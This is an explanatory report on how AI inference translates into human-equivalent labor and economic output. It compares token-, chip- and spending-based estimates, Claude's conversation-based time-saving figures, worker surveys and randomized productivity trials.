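# Measuring how much cognitive labor AI inference adds to the economy

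## What it means for AI to add labor to an economy

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft reports, write software, answer customers and translate documents, work that businesses also pay people to do. This is cognitive labor, meaning work that consists mostly of reading, thinking and writing. An AI system that takes over some of it has roughly the effect of extra staff, since the economy can produce more with the same people, or the same amount in fewer of their hours. No official statistic measures this effect. The national accounts, which governments use to calculate economic output, have no separate line for AI, and official counts of hours worked include only people's hours. Anyone who wants a figure has to build it from a chain of estimates, and the result depends heavily on where in the chain they stop.

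People ask this question largely because AI is spreading fast while productivity figures have changed little. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported that the traffic other companies' software sends to Google's models rose 40 percent in three months, to nearly 32 billion tokens (roughly word fragments) a minute, a pace that would nearly quadruple it in a year. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, expects data center construction to rank among the largest peacetime investment expansions in American history.

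Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). The average since 1947 is about 2.1 percent a year, based on figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter alone, but quarterly figures vary too much to show a trend. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) judged that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth was small so far. In their view, the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI came into wide use. They did most of that analysis in June, before the third-quarter figures existed.

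AI may do less useful work than the token counts suggest. It may do a great deal, but the hours it frees may not turn into extra goods and services. Or it may lead to extra goods and services that statisticians fail to record. These explanations can all be true at once, and it is hard to say how much each accounts for.

### Inference, tokens and agents

AI developers use their data centers for research, training and inference, as Carollo and colleagues describe. Research consists of experiments, often many small ones, in search of better or cheaper models. Training fits a new model, and for a leading model it can occupy tens of thousands of linked processors. Inference runs the trained model to produce output. Only inference does work for customers, so counting all the world's AI chips overstates the labor available from them today.

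Software splits a user's text into tokens before a model processes it. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, and the provider usually charges for both input and output tokens. Token counts are therefore the closest thing AI has to an electricity meter reading. They measure how much text a model processes and produces, but not how useful the result is. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve researchers Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out that comparing raw token prices is misleading because a more capable model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens for the same task. Comparing raw token volumes is misleading for the same reason.

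A simple chatbot answers a message and stops. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with software tools. It can open files, run a program, read the result and take another step, until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. One instruction from a person can start hours of activity. These agent hours are clock time, and they differ from human-equivalent hours, each of which is the work a competent person would do in one hour. The two measures can be far apart because an agent may finish in ten minutes what takes a person a day, or run all night and produce nothing usable.

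### What GDP and productivity measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of the value added by every industry in a country. Value added is a business's sales minus the cost of the energy, materials and services it buys and uses up in production (intermediate inputs). The US definitions are in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods. Labor productivity is real output divided by hours worked. Real output is output adjusted for price changes. Hours worked covers employees, the self-employed and unpaid family workers, and includes coffee breaks but not paid vacations.

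That definition excludes hours worked by machines, so AI labor can affect the figure only indirectly, when people produce more output in the same hours or the same output in fewer.

The Bureau explains the rest with an example of three companies that dig trenches. Alice employs ten people with shovels, who dig a mile a day. Bob employs two people and an excavator and also digs a mile a day, so his labor productivity is five times hers. But the excavator costs as much as eight more employees, so Alice and Bob have the same total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all inputs combined. Carlos has two people and an excavator, like Bob, but digs a mile and a half a day. His TFP is higher, for reasons such as better management or scheduling that are hard to observe directly.

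Bob's advantage over Alice comes from capital deepening, which means more equipment, software or other capital for each hour of work. The Bureau splits growth in labor productivity into capital deepening, changes in the skills of the workforce, and TFP. Its *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) attributes 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points of the 2.2 percent growth to these parts, respectively (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). TFP growth is the residual left after subtracting the contributions of the measured inputs. It includes the effects of economies of scale and better management as well as new technology, so a rise in TFP does not prove that AI caused it.

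AI fits awkwardly into this scheme because identical work from identical models can appear in different places in the accounts, depending on how a firm buys it. A firm that buys its own servers has acquired capital, much like Bob's excavator, while a firm that pays a provider by the token has bought an intermediate input. Soto and colleagues warn that statisticians may credit AI's gains to capital deepening when they belong to TFP, or the reverse. As in the trench example, if the AI costs as much as the labor it replaces, labor productivity can rise sharply while TFP stays the same.

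### The steps from inference to recorded output

Between a running model and a GDP figure lie several conversions, and something can go missing at each.

1. From inference run to tasks attempted: a good deal of computing goes into repeated tries at the same task, long intermediate text on the way to a short answer, and requests that nobody would have paid a person to handle.
2. From tasks attempted to tasks done well enough to use: some of the output is wrong, incomplete or beside the point, and somebody throws it away.
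3. From usable tasks to human hours saved: people spend time writing instructions, checking what comes back and correcting it, and that time reduces the saving.
4. From hours saved to extra output: freed hours raise output only if workers have something productive to do with them and no other part of the process holds them up.
5. From extra output to output in the statistics: part of the gain may take the form of better quality, lower prices or free use at home, which official measures capture badly or leave out.

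A hypothetical office illustrates how the losses build up. Five people work a combined 200 hours a week and write ten market reports for clients. Each report takes 20 hours: eight to draft, and twelve to collect figures, talk to the client and settle the conclusions. One week the office has an AI system draft all ten reports, so on paper the system has taken on 80 human-equivalent hours of work. These are gross hours, before subtracting failures and checking. The number of tokens used is a poor guide to the work done, since the staff ask for several versions of most drafts and keep one.

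Seven drafts are good enough to use. The staff write the other three by hand, which takes 24 hours. They also spend two hours on each of the ten drafts giving instructions and checking and correcting the result, which takes another 20 hours. Subtracting these 44 hours from the 80 gross hours leaves 36 net hours.

Ten reports now take 164 hours of human time, which leaves enough for two more. The office finishes only one more, because a senior partner reads every report before it goes out and has time for eleven. The staff spend the remaining twenty hours or so improving charts and taking longer lunches. Work that looked like 40 percent of the office's labor has raised its output by 10 percent. Soto and colleagues offer much the same explanation for why experiments find large gains from AI while national figures barely move: experiments typically time a single task, such as writing code, but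 a firm's output also depends on everything around the task.

Official statistics may miss even the 10 percent rise in output. Suppose rival offices have the same software, and competition pushes the price of a report from $3,000 to $2,700. The office's weekly revenue falls from $30,000 to $29,700, although it is producing more. Statisticians will correctly record a 10 percent rise in real output if their price index captures the lower price, but a 1 percent fall if it doesn't. This error is especially likely for services, because statisticians often calculate their output from revenue.

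The office could also have kept to ten reports and sent people home early. At the old price per report, and ignoring the cost of the AI, its labor productivity would have risen by 22 percent, more than twice the gain from producing the extra report. GDP would not have changed until the workers used their freed hours to produce something else. A jump in one firm's output per hour is therefore weak evidence of how much the whole economy's output has grown.

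### Capacity, use and contribution

The labor AI adds to an economy can be measured as capacity, use or contribution. Capacity is how much labor AI could supply, use is how much work it is doing, and contribution is how much more the economy produces because of it. For example, an office's AI subscription might cover several hundred drafts a week, while the staff ask for ten and the office sells one more report as a result. The capacity is several hundred drafts, the use is ten drafts, and the contribution is one report.

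Estimates of capacity start from chips or from what models can do in tests. The research group Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that OpenAI had the hardware to deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks its GPT-5 model could perform, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. It added that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people, since the model could not do everything those jobs involve. Tests of the longest task a model can complete also give evidence about capacity, but Soto and colleagues stress that they measure whether a task is technically feasible, not whether it is profitable to hand it to AI. A firm must first connect the model to its systems, often at considerable cost, and then pay for every run.

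Evidence about AI use comes from token counts, payments to providers and surveys. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note that draws on Census Bureau data, about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. A survey of executives by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found adoption widespread but shallow. Both findings can be right because larger firms are generally more likely to use AI, so a count that weights all firms equally understates how many people work at one that uses it. Neither finding measures the hours of work involved, since a firm that tried a chatbot once last week and a firm that runs agents all day can both count as adopters.

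Contribution is the hardest to observe, and it is easily confused with another effect of AI on GDP. Furman used the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy to estimate that the data center buildout by itself had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the stock market gains that came with the boom raised the estimate to about 0.6 percent. Both estimates measure the effects of spending, which would appear in GDP even if the finished data centers stood idle. AI adds labor when people use the data centers, and Furman left that effect out of the simulation. He believes a small gain of that kind has begun, though he calls the signs of it debatable. Executives in the Baslandze survey also reported positive effects on productivity, but the gains that the researchers could measure were smaller than the ones the executives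 perceived.

AI's capacity for labor is usually larger than its use, which is in turn larger than its contribution to the economy. But the contribution can also be larger than the capacity suggests. Epoch AI expects future systems to do tasks that no person could do, and these can't be sensibly measured in human-equivalent hours. Carollo and colleagues think AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development. A discovery that took a model an afternoon could be worth more to the economy over ten years than all the drafts the imaginary office requests.

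## From tokens and chips to human-equivalent workers

Turning a quantity of inference into a number of workers takes a single division:

*workers = inference done in a day ÷ inference that matches one person's working day*

The number of human-equivalent workers is total AI inference divided by the inference needed to do one worker's work. Inference can be measured in tokens, chip time, arithmetic operations or dollars. AI companies publish figures for the total, or figures close to it. The amount needed per worker is guesswork, and the published guesses differ more than a hundredfold. The result is equivalent to a count of gross hours.

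### What token volumes count

Google publishes the most data on its token volume. Other companies' software reaches its models through application programming interfaces (APIs), and that traffic grew from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to 16 billion in early 2026 and nearly 32 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's series. The latest rate comes to about 46 trillion tokens a day. In May 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that the company processed more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, up from 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. That is a little over 100 trillion a day, and API traffic was then about a quarter of it.

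OpenAI's APIs handled more than 15 billion tokens a minute at the end of March 2026, according to the technology news site The Stack. That is about 22 trillion a day, not counting ChatGPT, which had over 900 million weekly users. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, handled 137 trillion tokens a week in early September, 20 times its volume at the start of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). Adding that roughly 20 trillion a day to the other totals would count some tokens twice, because part of OpenRouter's traffic goes to Google's and OpenAI's models.

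These totals lump together the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. An agent reads far more than it writes, because at every step it rereads its instructions, its files and the record of what it has done so far. *Compute as People*, a blog post by Milkweed, cites tests in which agents worked for eight hours on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. An average run used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens, a ratio of 58 to 1. Much of that input is repeated text, so providers can store the computation and reuse it, and they charge much less for this cached input. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, an early 2026 estimate from 01.me, even treats an agent's input as free. If Google's API customers all ran agents like those on RE-Bench, fewer than one trillion of the 46 trillion daily tokens would be output. If they all ran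 simple chatbots, the output could be many times larger.

Models also differ in how many tokens they use for the same job. Reasoning models produce long intermediate text before they answer. Gemini Flash 2.5 used about 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, cited in The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total* (2025). Some of the growth in Google's volume that summer therefore came from longer answers to the same questions. More recently, Pichai said that use of Google's internal developer tools rose from half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to more than three trillion in May, but it is very unlikely that the company's engineers got six times as much done.

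### Epoch AI's seven million workers

Epoch AI published the best-documented conversion in October 2025, for OpenAI and its leading model at the time, GPT-5. It called the conversion speculative and gave the assumptions behind each step.

Epoch AI began by estimating how many tokens GPT-5 generates in a day, once from OpenAI's chips and once from users' messages. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had AI chips with the combined computing power of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s. About 44 percent of that, equivalent to 480,000 H100s, was used for inference. Chips that serve customers are often idle until data or the next request arrives, so Epoch AI assumed that they reach only 5 to 30 percent of their theoretical speed. At that rate, they perform around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day.

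For each token, a model needs about two operations per parameter it activates. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 activates between 50 billion and 300 billion of them, so each token takes 100 billion to 600 billion operations. Dividing 10²⁵ operations a day by that range gives between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI based one estimate on message counts, extrapolating from 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025 to about 4 billion in September. At an average of 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. It assumed that API customers add another 25%, for a total of 20 trillion. Mixing this with the other estimate gave a median of 19 trillion.

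This number has two problems. Four fifths of the tokens in the second calculation come from ChatGPT, where people also ask about recipes, homework and their health, and no employer would have paid for most of that. Epoch AI also found its 19 trillion comparable to the 35 trillion tokens a day that Google was handling in mid-2025, although Google counts both input and output tokens and Epoch AI was estimating only GPT-5's output.

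Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens make up a human working day. People think far more than they speak or write, so it assumed that they think at about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that comes to about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

The 80 million figure treats a token from GPT-5 as equal to a token of human thought, but Epoch AI itself points out that the exchange rate varies by task. GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a translator's thinking time would suggest, so the figure understates its work on translation. The same conversion can overstate the work done for heavy users. OpenAI's top user consumes 100 billion tokens a month (Sunil, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s top user consumes 100 billion tokens a month*), which at 240,000 tokens a day per worker would equal a staff of 14,000. Pichai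 said that top companies process about a trillion tokens a day, which for a single company would equal more than four million extra workers, twice the headcount of the world's largest employer. These results are implausibly high partly because the volumes probably include input tokens. But even if agents wrote only a fiftieth of the top user's tokens, that would still equal hundreds of people thinking full time.

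Epoch AI's other method counts the tokens a model uses to finish a task. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, gives models software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and one million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour workday of such tasks would need 0.8 million to 8 million tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by these figures gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

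Epoch AI combined the methods to get its median of 7 million and a 90 percent interval whose top is 750 times its bottom. The median lies in the middle of the range from METR's tasks, so the thinking-speed method probably does little except raise the interval's upper end.

The task-based method is the better of the two because it compares finished work with finished work, but its sample is narrow. METR's tasks are software problems with a clear test of success, and most of what people ask ChatGPT is nothing like them. A model might use 500 tokens to write a good email that would take a person ten minutes. At that rate, a working day of emails would need only 24,000 tokens, and OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would equal the work of nearly 800 million people writing emails.

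### Counting brains and chips

An older method divides the available computing power by that of a human brain, without counting tokens. Epoch AI applied it to OpenAI for comparison. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day, OpenAI's 10²⁵ daily operations correspond to roughly 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000.

Epoch AI describes this result as around 500 times smaller than its own, which appears to be a mistake, since its estimate of 7 million is only 60 to 70 times as large. The comparison also assumes that brains run around the clock while workers work eight hours a day. Counting only a brain's working hours raises the smaller estimate to about 350,000 and reduces the gap to a factor of 20.

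The method is unreliable even with the arithmetic corrected. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, as Epoch AI concedes, and even an exact figure would not help much. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers using a tiny fraction of the computation a person's brain performs to do the same. There is no reason to expect a language model and a brain to need equal amounts of computation to write a legal summary or fix a bug.

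Chip time per task is a more useful measure. Milkweed used METR's results to estimate that about $80 of API use did 13 hours of human work, or about $6 per hour of work. That was half the price of renting an H100 from Amazon for an hour, so Milkweed concluded that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already solve. The world had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. If all of them ran inference, they would do 8 million hours of human work every hour. Milkweed compared that with a billion knowledge workers and concluded that AI could add the equivalent of about 1 percent more workers at most.

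The comparison understates the capacity because chips run nights and weekends. A full-time employee works 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so supplying 8 million human hours in every hour of the week would take about 34 million employees, or 3.4 percent of the billion. However, the half-hour figure depends on a rental price. If an H100 rented for $3 an hour instead of $12, the same $6 would buy two hours of chip time, and the number of workers would fall by three quarters.

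Applying Milkweed's ratio to the 480,000 chips that Epoch AI assigned to OpenAI's inference gives 23 million human hours a day, or 2.9 million workers on eight-hour days. This is near the bottom of Epoch AI's task-based range. Both calculations draw on METR's software tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

The estimate from 01.me covers the whole world and defines a worker differently, as an agent that writes 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week. It assumes that a server with eight chips can sustain 1,500 tokens a second after half its capacity is set aside for peaks in demand, so each server supports 15 agents. With 3.6 million chips running inference, this gives about 6.8 million workers. Dividing the AI industry's revenue by the cost of an agent's tokens gives 5 million to 11 million, and dividing the available electricity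 by the power an agent draws gives 15 million. The chip-based figure counts agents running at the same time, so, like Milkweed's, it would be about four times as large if the agents worked in shifts.

Defining a worker by writing speed gives inconsistent results across tasks. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second produces 2.9 million in an eight-hour day, well within Epoch AI's range. But 01.me argues that on code and documents such an agent does 10 to 100 times as much as a person working without AI, while on tasks that involve clicking through ordinary office software it does no better than a person and is often slower. So 6.8 million agents could do the work of 68 million to 680 million people, or of fewer than 6.8 million, depending on the job. 01.me counts agent hours, and converting them to human-equivalent hours requires the same kind of task evidence that Epoch AI needed.

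### Counting dollars

We can also estimate human-equivalent workers from spending, without counting tokens or chips. If customers pay $100 billion a year for inference and an hour of human-equivalent work costs them $5, they are buying 20 billion hours of work a year. A full-time job is about 2,000 hours a year, so that is the work of 10 million people.

Several estimates of the hourly price are near $5. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 costs $1 to $10 on an hour-long software task, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. Milkweed's figure is about $6. For an agent running GPT-5.4, 01.me calculates a monthly token bill of $864 for 160 hours, or $5.40 an hour. The eight-hour RE-Bench runs were more expensive at $123 each, or about $15 an hour, though human experts received $1,855 for the same amount of time and better use of caching would have cut the agents' bill. At $1 an hour, the $100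 billion buys the work of 50 million people, or 3.3 million at $15.

The result also depends on whose spending is counted. In 01.me's breakdown, the infrastructure for one agent costs about $125 a month, but the margins of the cloud company, the model developer and the software firm raise the final customer's price to about $2,950. That is roughly $0.80 an hour for infrastructure and $18 for the finished product. The $100 billion therefore pays for more than 60 million workers if it is what AI companies spend on infrastructure, but fewer than 3 million if it is what businesses spend on finished AI products. Readers need to know which kind of spending a press figure measures before converting it to workers.

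Spending is better evidence than a token count of what buyers expect to gain, because a customer who pays by the token has a reason to stop when the output isn't worth the bill. That reason weakens when a flat subscription covers the tokens or the employer sells them. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* that OpenAI's researchers use about $600 of tokens a day and some use more than $7,000. At $5 an hour, $600 buys 120 human-equivalent hours, the daily work of 15 people, and $7,000 buys the daily work of 175. A person can hardly brief 175 assistants in a day, let alone read their work, so a good part of those tokens must go on work that a human team would have done more economically or not at all.

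### The estimate with late-2026 figures

Epoch AI's calculation is more than a year old, and both its numerator and its denominator have changed since then. For the numerator, Google's API traffic of 46 trillion tokens a day is the newest large figure available. It is a better starting point than ChatGPT's messages because businesses and developers pay for it and are more likely to use it for work.

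The denominator has to include the tokens a model reads, since Google's total does. RE-Bench agents used nearly 30 million tokens in eight hours, and the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 was 8 million. Ten million is a plausible round number between them, though no one has measured an average for the paid work that agents do in 2026.

Token prices provide a rough check. Pichai told developers that companies processing a trillion tokens a day would save over $1 billion a year if they moved 80 percent of the work to a new Google model that cost less than half as much as comparable models. That saving is about $3.40 per million tokens, so the models they were using must have cost between $3.40 and $7 per million. At those prices, ten million tokens cost $34 to $70 per working day, or $4 to $9 an hour, close to the estimates of $5 and $6.

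Dividing 46 trillion by 10 million gives 4.6 million workers. The table shows how the answer moves when one of the two numbers changes.

| Case | Tokens a day | Tokens per working day | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's API, working estimate | 46 trillion | 10 million | 4.6 million |
| OpenAI's API (March) | 22 trillion | 10 million | 2.2 million |
| All Google products (May) | 103 trillion | 10 million | 10 million |
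| Google's API, RE-Bench agents | 46 trillion | 30 million | 1.5 million |
| Google's API, GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 46 trillion | 0.8 to 8 million | 6 to 58 million |
| Google's API, speed of human thought | 46 trillion | 240,000 | 190 million |

The estimate changes by less than a factor of five depending on which company's tokens are counted, but by a factor of 125 depending on the number of tokens assumed per working day. A survey of how many tokens agents use on ordinary paid tasks, such as bookkeeping and contract review, would therefore narrow the range a great deal, while better data on token volumes would do little.

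The estimate in the row for METR's tasks is probably too high. Epoch AI priced GPT-5's tokens on those tasks as output, but Google's total is mostly input if its customers run agents. If Google's tokens had the same mix of input and output as those in RE-Bench, its models would generate about 0.8 trillion output tokens a day, and the same division would give between 100,000 and 1 million workers.

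The 4.6 million figure is not comparable to Epoch AI's 7 million, so the lower number does not mean that AI's labor has shrunk. Epoch AI estimated one company's output tokens, most of them in ChatGPT, while the newer figure counts all the tokens that another company's API customers send and receive. Agents in 2026 also use far more tokens than chatbots did in 2025 and do harder work with them. A worker count reflects that improvement in quality only if someone re-measures the tokens needed per working day for each generation of models.

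Forecasts that keep this number constant, or let it fall as fast as prices, tend to go wrong. Milkweed noted that the price of GPT-4-quality text had dropped from $40 per million tokens to $0.10 in under two years. If costs kept falling at least tenfold a year, there would be enough computing power to match 1 percent of the world's knowledge workers in 2025, 10 percent in 2026 and all of them in 2027. In early 2026, 01.me put the share at 0.7 percent, or about 3 percent with agents working in shifts. 01.me attributes this to developers spending the savings from cheaper computing on more capable and accurate models instead of more workers, which keeps the price of an agent's working day about the same. It expects that to change around 2028, once smaller and cheaper models are good enough for routine jobs.

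These estimates also differ in whether they measure capacity or use. Milkweed's calculation and 01.me's chip count measure how much work the hardware could do with enough customers, while Google's 46 trillion tokens are what customers sent and received. Epoch AI combined the two by averaging an estimate based on chips with one based on messages. It assumed that chips run at 5 to 30 percent of full speed, which brings the chip estimate closer to actual use, but that sixfold range alone makes the number of workers uncertain by a factor of six.

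All of the methods apply only to tasks that AI can already do, a limit Epoch AI noted for its own method, whereas human workers can move to another task when the first runs out. If agents can draft a firm's contracts but can't negotiate them, the firm can use only as much AI labor as drafting its contracts takes, even if the chips could supply the equivalent of millions of workers.

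## From completed tasks to hours saved

The token method stalls on one number, the tokens in a working day, which nobody has measured for ordinary jobs. Another method leaves tokens out. It starts from the tasks people give to AI and asks how long each would have taken a person:

*hours saved = hours the task takes without AI − hours it takes with AI*

The total hours that tasks would have taken without AI are gross hours, and the total hours saved are closer to net hours. Because the tasks were done with AI, someone has to estimate how long they would have taken without it. The estimate depends a good deal on whether an AI model makes it from transcripts, workers make it from memory, or researchers time a second group doing the same job unaided.

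### Claude's estimates from 100,000 conversations

In *Estimating AI Productivity Gains from Claude Conversations*, published in November 2025, Anthropic used its AI model, Claude, to analyze 100,000 conversations from its chat service, Claude.ai. For each one, Claude estimated how long a skilled professional would need for the task without AI and how long the user had spent on it with Claude's help. If a memo would have taken an hour and the user finished it in twelve minutes, the saving is 80 percent.

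Anthropic then matched the conversations to O*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation. It took the median time estimate for each task and multiplied it by the occupation's average wage. Without Claude, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours and cost $55 in wages, and Claude cut the time by about 80 percent. Management tasks averaged two hours and food preparation tasks about half an hour. Time savings ranged from 20 percent for checking diagnostic images, which experts already do quickly, to about 95 percent for compiling information from reports. At the extreme, users spent 11 minutes on curriculum planning that Claude judged to be four and a half hours' work.

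Anthropic tested these estimates in two ways. The first test reworded the instructions on 1,800 conversations, and the estimates from different wordings had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. The estimates were therefore stable, though they could still be wrong. The second, harder test used 1,000 tickets from open-source software projects, each with the developer's own estimate and the time the developer logged. Claude saw only the ticket's title and description. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the logged times, where 1 would mean that it put every task in the right order of length. The developers' estimates reached 0.50, but the developers knew the code and had done similar jobs.

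This is a respectable result, but rank correlation measures only order, so doubling every estimate would not change the score. On a correlation that also takes account of proportions, Claude was further behind, at 0.46 against 0.67. It overestimated short tasks, underestimated long ones, and its estimates were too high overall. Errors like these strongly affect the estimated saving. If Claude estimated 90 minutes for a job that would have taken 45, and the user finished it in 18, the estimated saving would be 80 percent when the true saving was 60 percent.

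The tickets also tested only Claude's estimates of how long tasks take without AI. Nobody timed the Claude users, so Claude estimated their time with AI too, based only on the chat. If a lawyer spends a minute getting a draft clause from Claude and an hour rewriting it in a word processor, only the minute is counted. For this reason, Anthropic thinks its estimates of time saved are probably somewhat too high.

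Anthropic had Claude estimate how much of each occupation's time goes to each task. It assigned no gain to tasks that never appeared in the sample and weighted the others by the wages paid for them nationally. METR (2026) summarizes the calculation as the share of wages that goes to tasks Claude helps with, about 11 percent, multiplied by the natural logarithm of a fivefold speedup, 1.6. The result is a gain of roughly 17 or 18 percent. Anthropic assumed that full adoption of AI would take ten years, so the gain is 1.8 percent a year, which would nearly double recent productivity growth.

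The figure assumes that models stay at their 2025 level and that every worker uses them, so Anthropic did not offer it as a forecast. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has since cut the figure roughly in half to account for tasks that Claude fails.

### Later data on use

Estimates of task length are sensitive to method. For *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million Claude.ai conversations in mid-November 2025 and found that the average task would take a person 3.1 hours alone and took about 15 minutes with Claude. The 3.1 hours is more than twice the 1.4 hours Anthropic published in November. Anthropic had adjusted its instructions to Claude and drawn a new sample, and users' tasks are unlikely to have doubled in length. In a February 2026 sample, Anthropic (2026) found that the time a person would need alone had fallen by only about two minutes.

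Much of this time isn't labor in the economic sense. Only 46 percent of the November conversations were for work, and the rest were for coursework or personal use. In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) classified 14.65 million interactions with Google's AI products in April 2026 and put work at only 14 percent of conversational use, so counting all the hours would overstate paid work several times over.

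Iscenko and colleagues did not try to measure time saved, and they warn that a finished conversation doesn't show that the user saved any. They found some AI use in occupations that cover 88 percent of American employment, but in the median occupation with any use, people used it for only 21 percent of the tasks. In non-routine office and professional work, fewer than one conversation in ten was an attempt to hand over a whole task. The sample leaves out paid traffic from other companies' software, where full automation is probably more common.

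In its June 2026 report on Claude use, Anthropic compared each occupation's wages with the number of tokens people use on its tasks. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens. Token counts are therefore a rough guide to the value of work, but a weak one for any particular job. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about their tasks use a twentieth as many tokens.

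### What workers report

Workers can account for time that a transcript doesn't show, such as the time they spent fixing the result. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a quarterly online survey that is representative of Americans aged 18 to 64. They ask people who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same amount of work without it. Their latest estimate is that generative AI saved 2.17 percent of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.41 percent at the end of 2024. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the series on its data service, FRED, as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. About 150 million Americans of that age have jobs, so the time saved equals the work hours of a little over three million of them.

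The same survey allows a rough comparison with Claude's estimate of 80 percent. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2 percent of employed adults used generative AI for work in the past week, and that they used it in 6.3 percent of all work hours. So in every 100 hours worked, people spent 6.3 with AI and would have needed about 2.2 more without it. Work that would have taken 8.5 hours took 6.3, a saving of about 26 percent, which is about a third of Claude's estimate. Some of the difference probably comes from editing and checking that wasn't visible to Claude, and some from workers counting an hour as AI-assisted when they used a chatbot for only five minutes.

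The growth in total time saved since 2024 has come almost entirely from new users. The figures for mid-2026 imply that the average user saves about 5.5 percent of working hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. The figure was 5.4 percent in November 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*. Models are far better now and have probably saved their users some extra time, but the survey may miss some of it. Its top answer is more than four hours a week, and a fifth of users already reported four hours or more in 2024. Someone whose saving has since risen from five hours a week to fifteen would give the same answer as before. New users may also save less time than early users, which would lower the average.

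Time savings also vary widely between workers, which an average does not show. In another survey of workers, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), users' working time fell by 3.8 percent on average, but about half of them saved almost no time. A minority reported savings of more than 20 percent, and a few said that AI had made their work take longer.

Surveys by companies that sell AI give much higher numbers. OpenAI surveyed 9,000 employees at around 100 organizations in 2025, and many reported saving 40 to 60 minutes a day, or three to five hours a week, according to Asianet Newsable. At JetBrains, which builds AI coding tools, technical staff who said a coding agent had saved them time reported a median saving of 10 hours in the past week, according to *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026). Programmers probably gain more than most workers, but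 only about 16 percent of JetBrains employees took part, and people who work for a maker of AI coding tools are hardly typical users.

All of these answers depend on people's ability to judge time, and experimental evidence suggests they judge it badly when AI is involved. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people short tasks, such as simple arithmetic or editing a sentence, and randomly assigned them to work alone or with a chatbot. A separate group predicted how long the tasks would take. This group expected AI to save 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5, which was too little to distinguish from chance. On the easiest tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower. The group predicted the time without AI well, at 99 seconds against an actual 94. But they predicted 43 seconds with AI when the actual time was 86, because they underestimated how long it takes to write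 a prompt and read the answer.

These tasks were much smaller than the ones Claude users bring, and the fixed time it takes to type a request matters less when the job would take an afternoon. Yu and colleagues also studied predictions, whereas Bick, Blandin and Deming ask people about work they have already done. Looking back may not make estimates more accurate, though, since programmers in METR's 2025 trial were still far too optimistic after finishing the work.

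### Randomized trials of single tasks

In a randomized trial, a second group does the work without AI, so nobody has to estimate what that would have been like. Anthropic listed earlier trials with results of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and one in which AI made people slower. All are well short of 80 percent. The 26 and 14 percent results measure extra output in the same time, so the equivalent time savings are even smaller. A person who gets through 14 percent more work in an hour spends 12 percent less time on each item. The table puts the four positive results and the one from Yu and colleagues on the same scale.

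| Who did what | AI tool | Result | Time saved per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers building a small web server | GitHub Copilot, 2022 | 56% less time | 56% |
| Professionals doing short writing tasks | ChatGPT, early 2023 | 40% less time | 40% |
| Programmers at three companies doing their usual work | GitHub Copilot, 2022–2023 | 26% more tasks completed | 21% |
| Customer support staff answering chats | Assistant built on GPT-3, 2020–2021 | 14% more issues resolved per hour | 12% |
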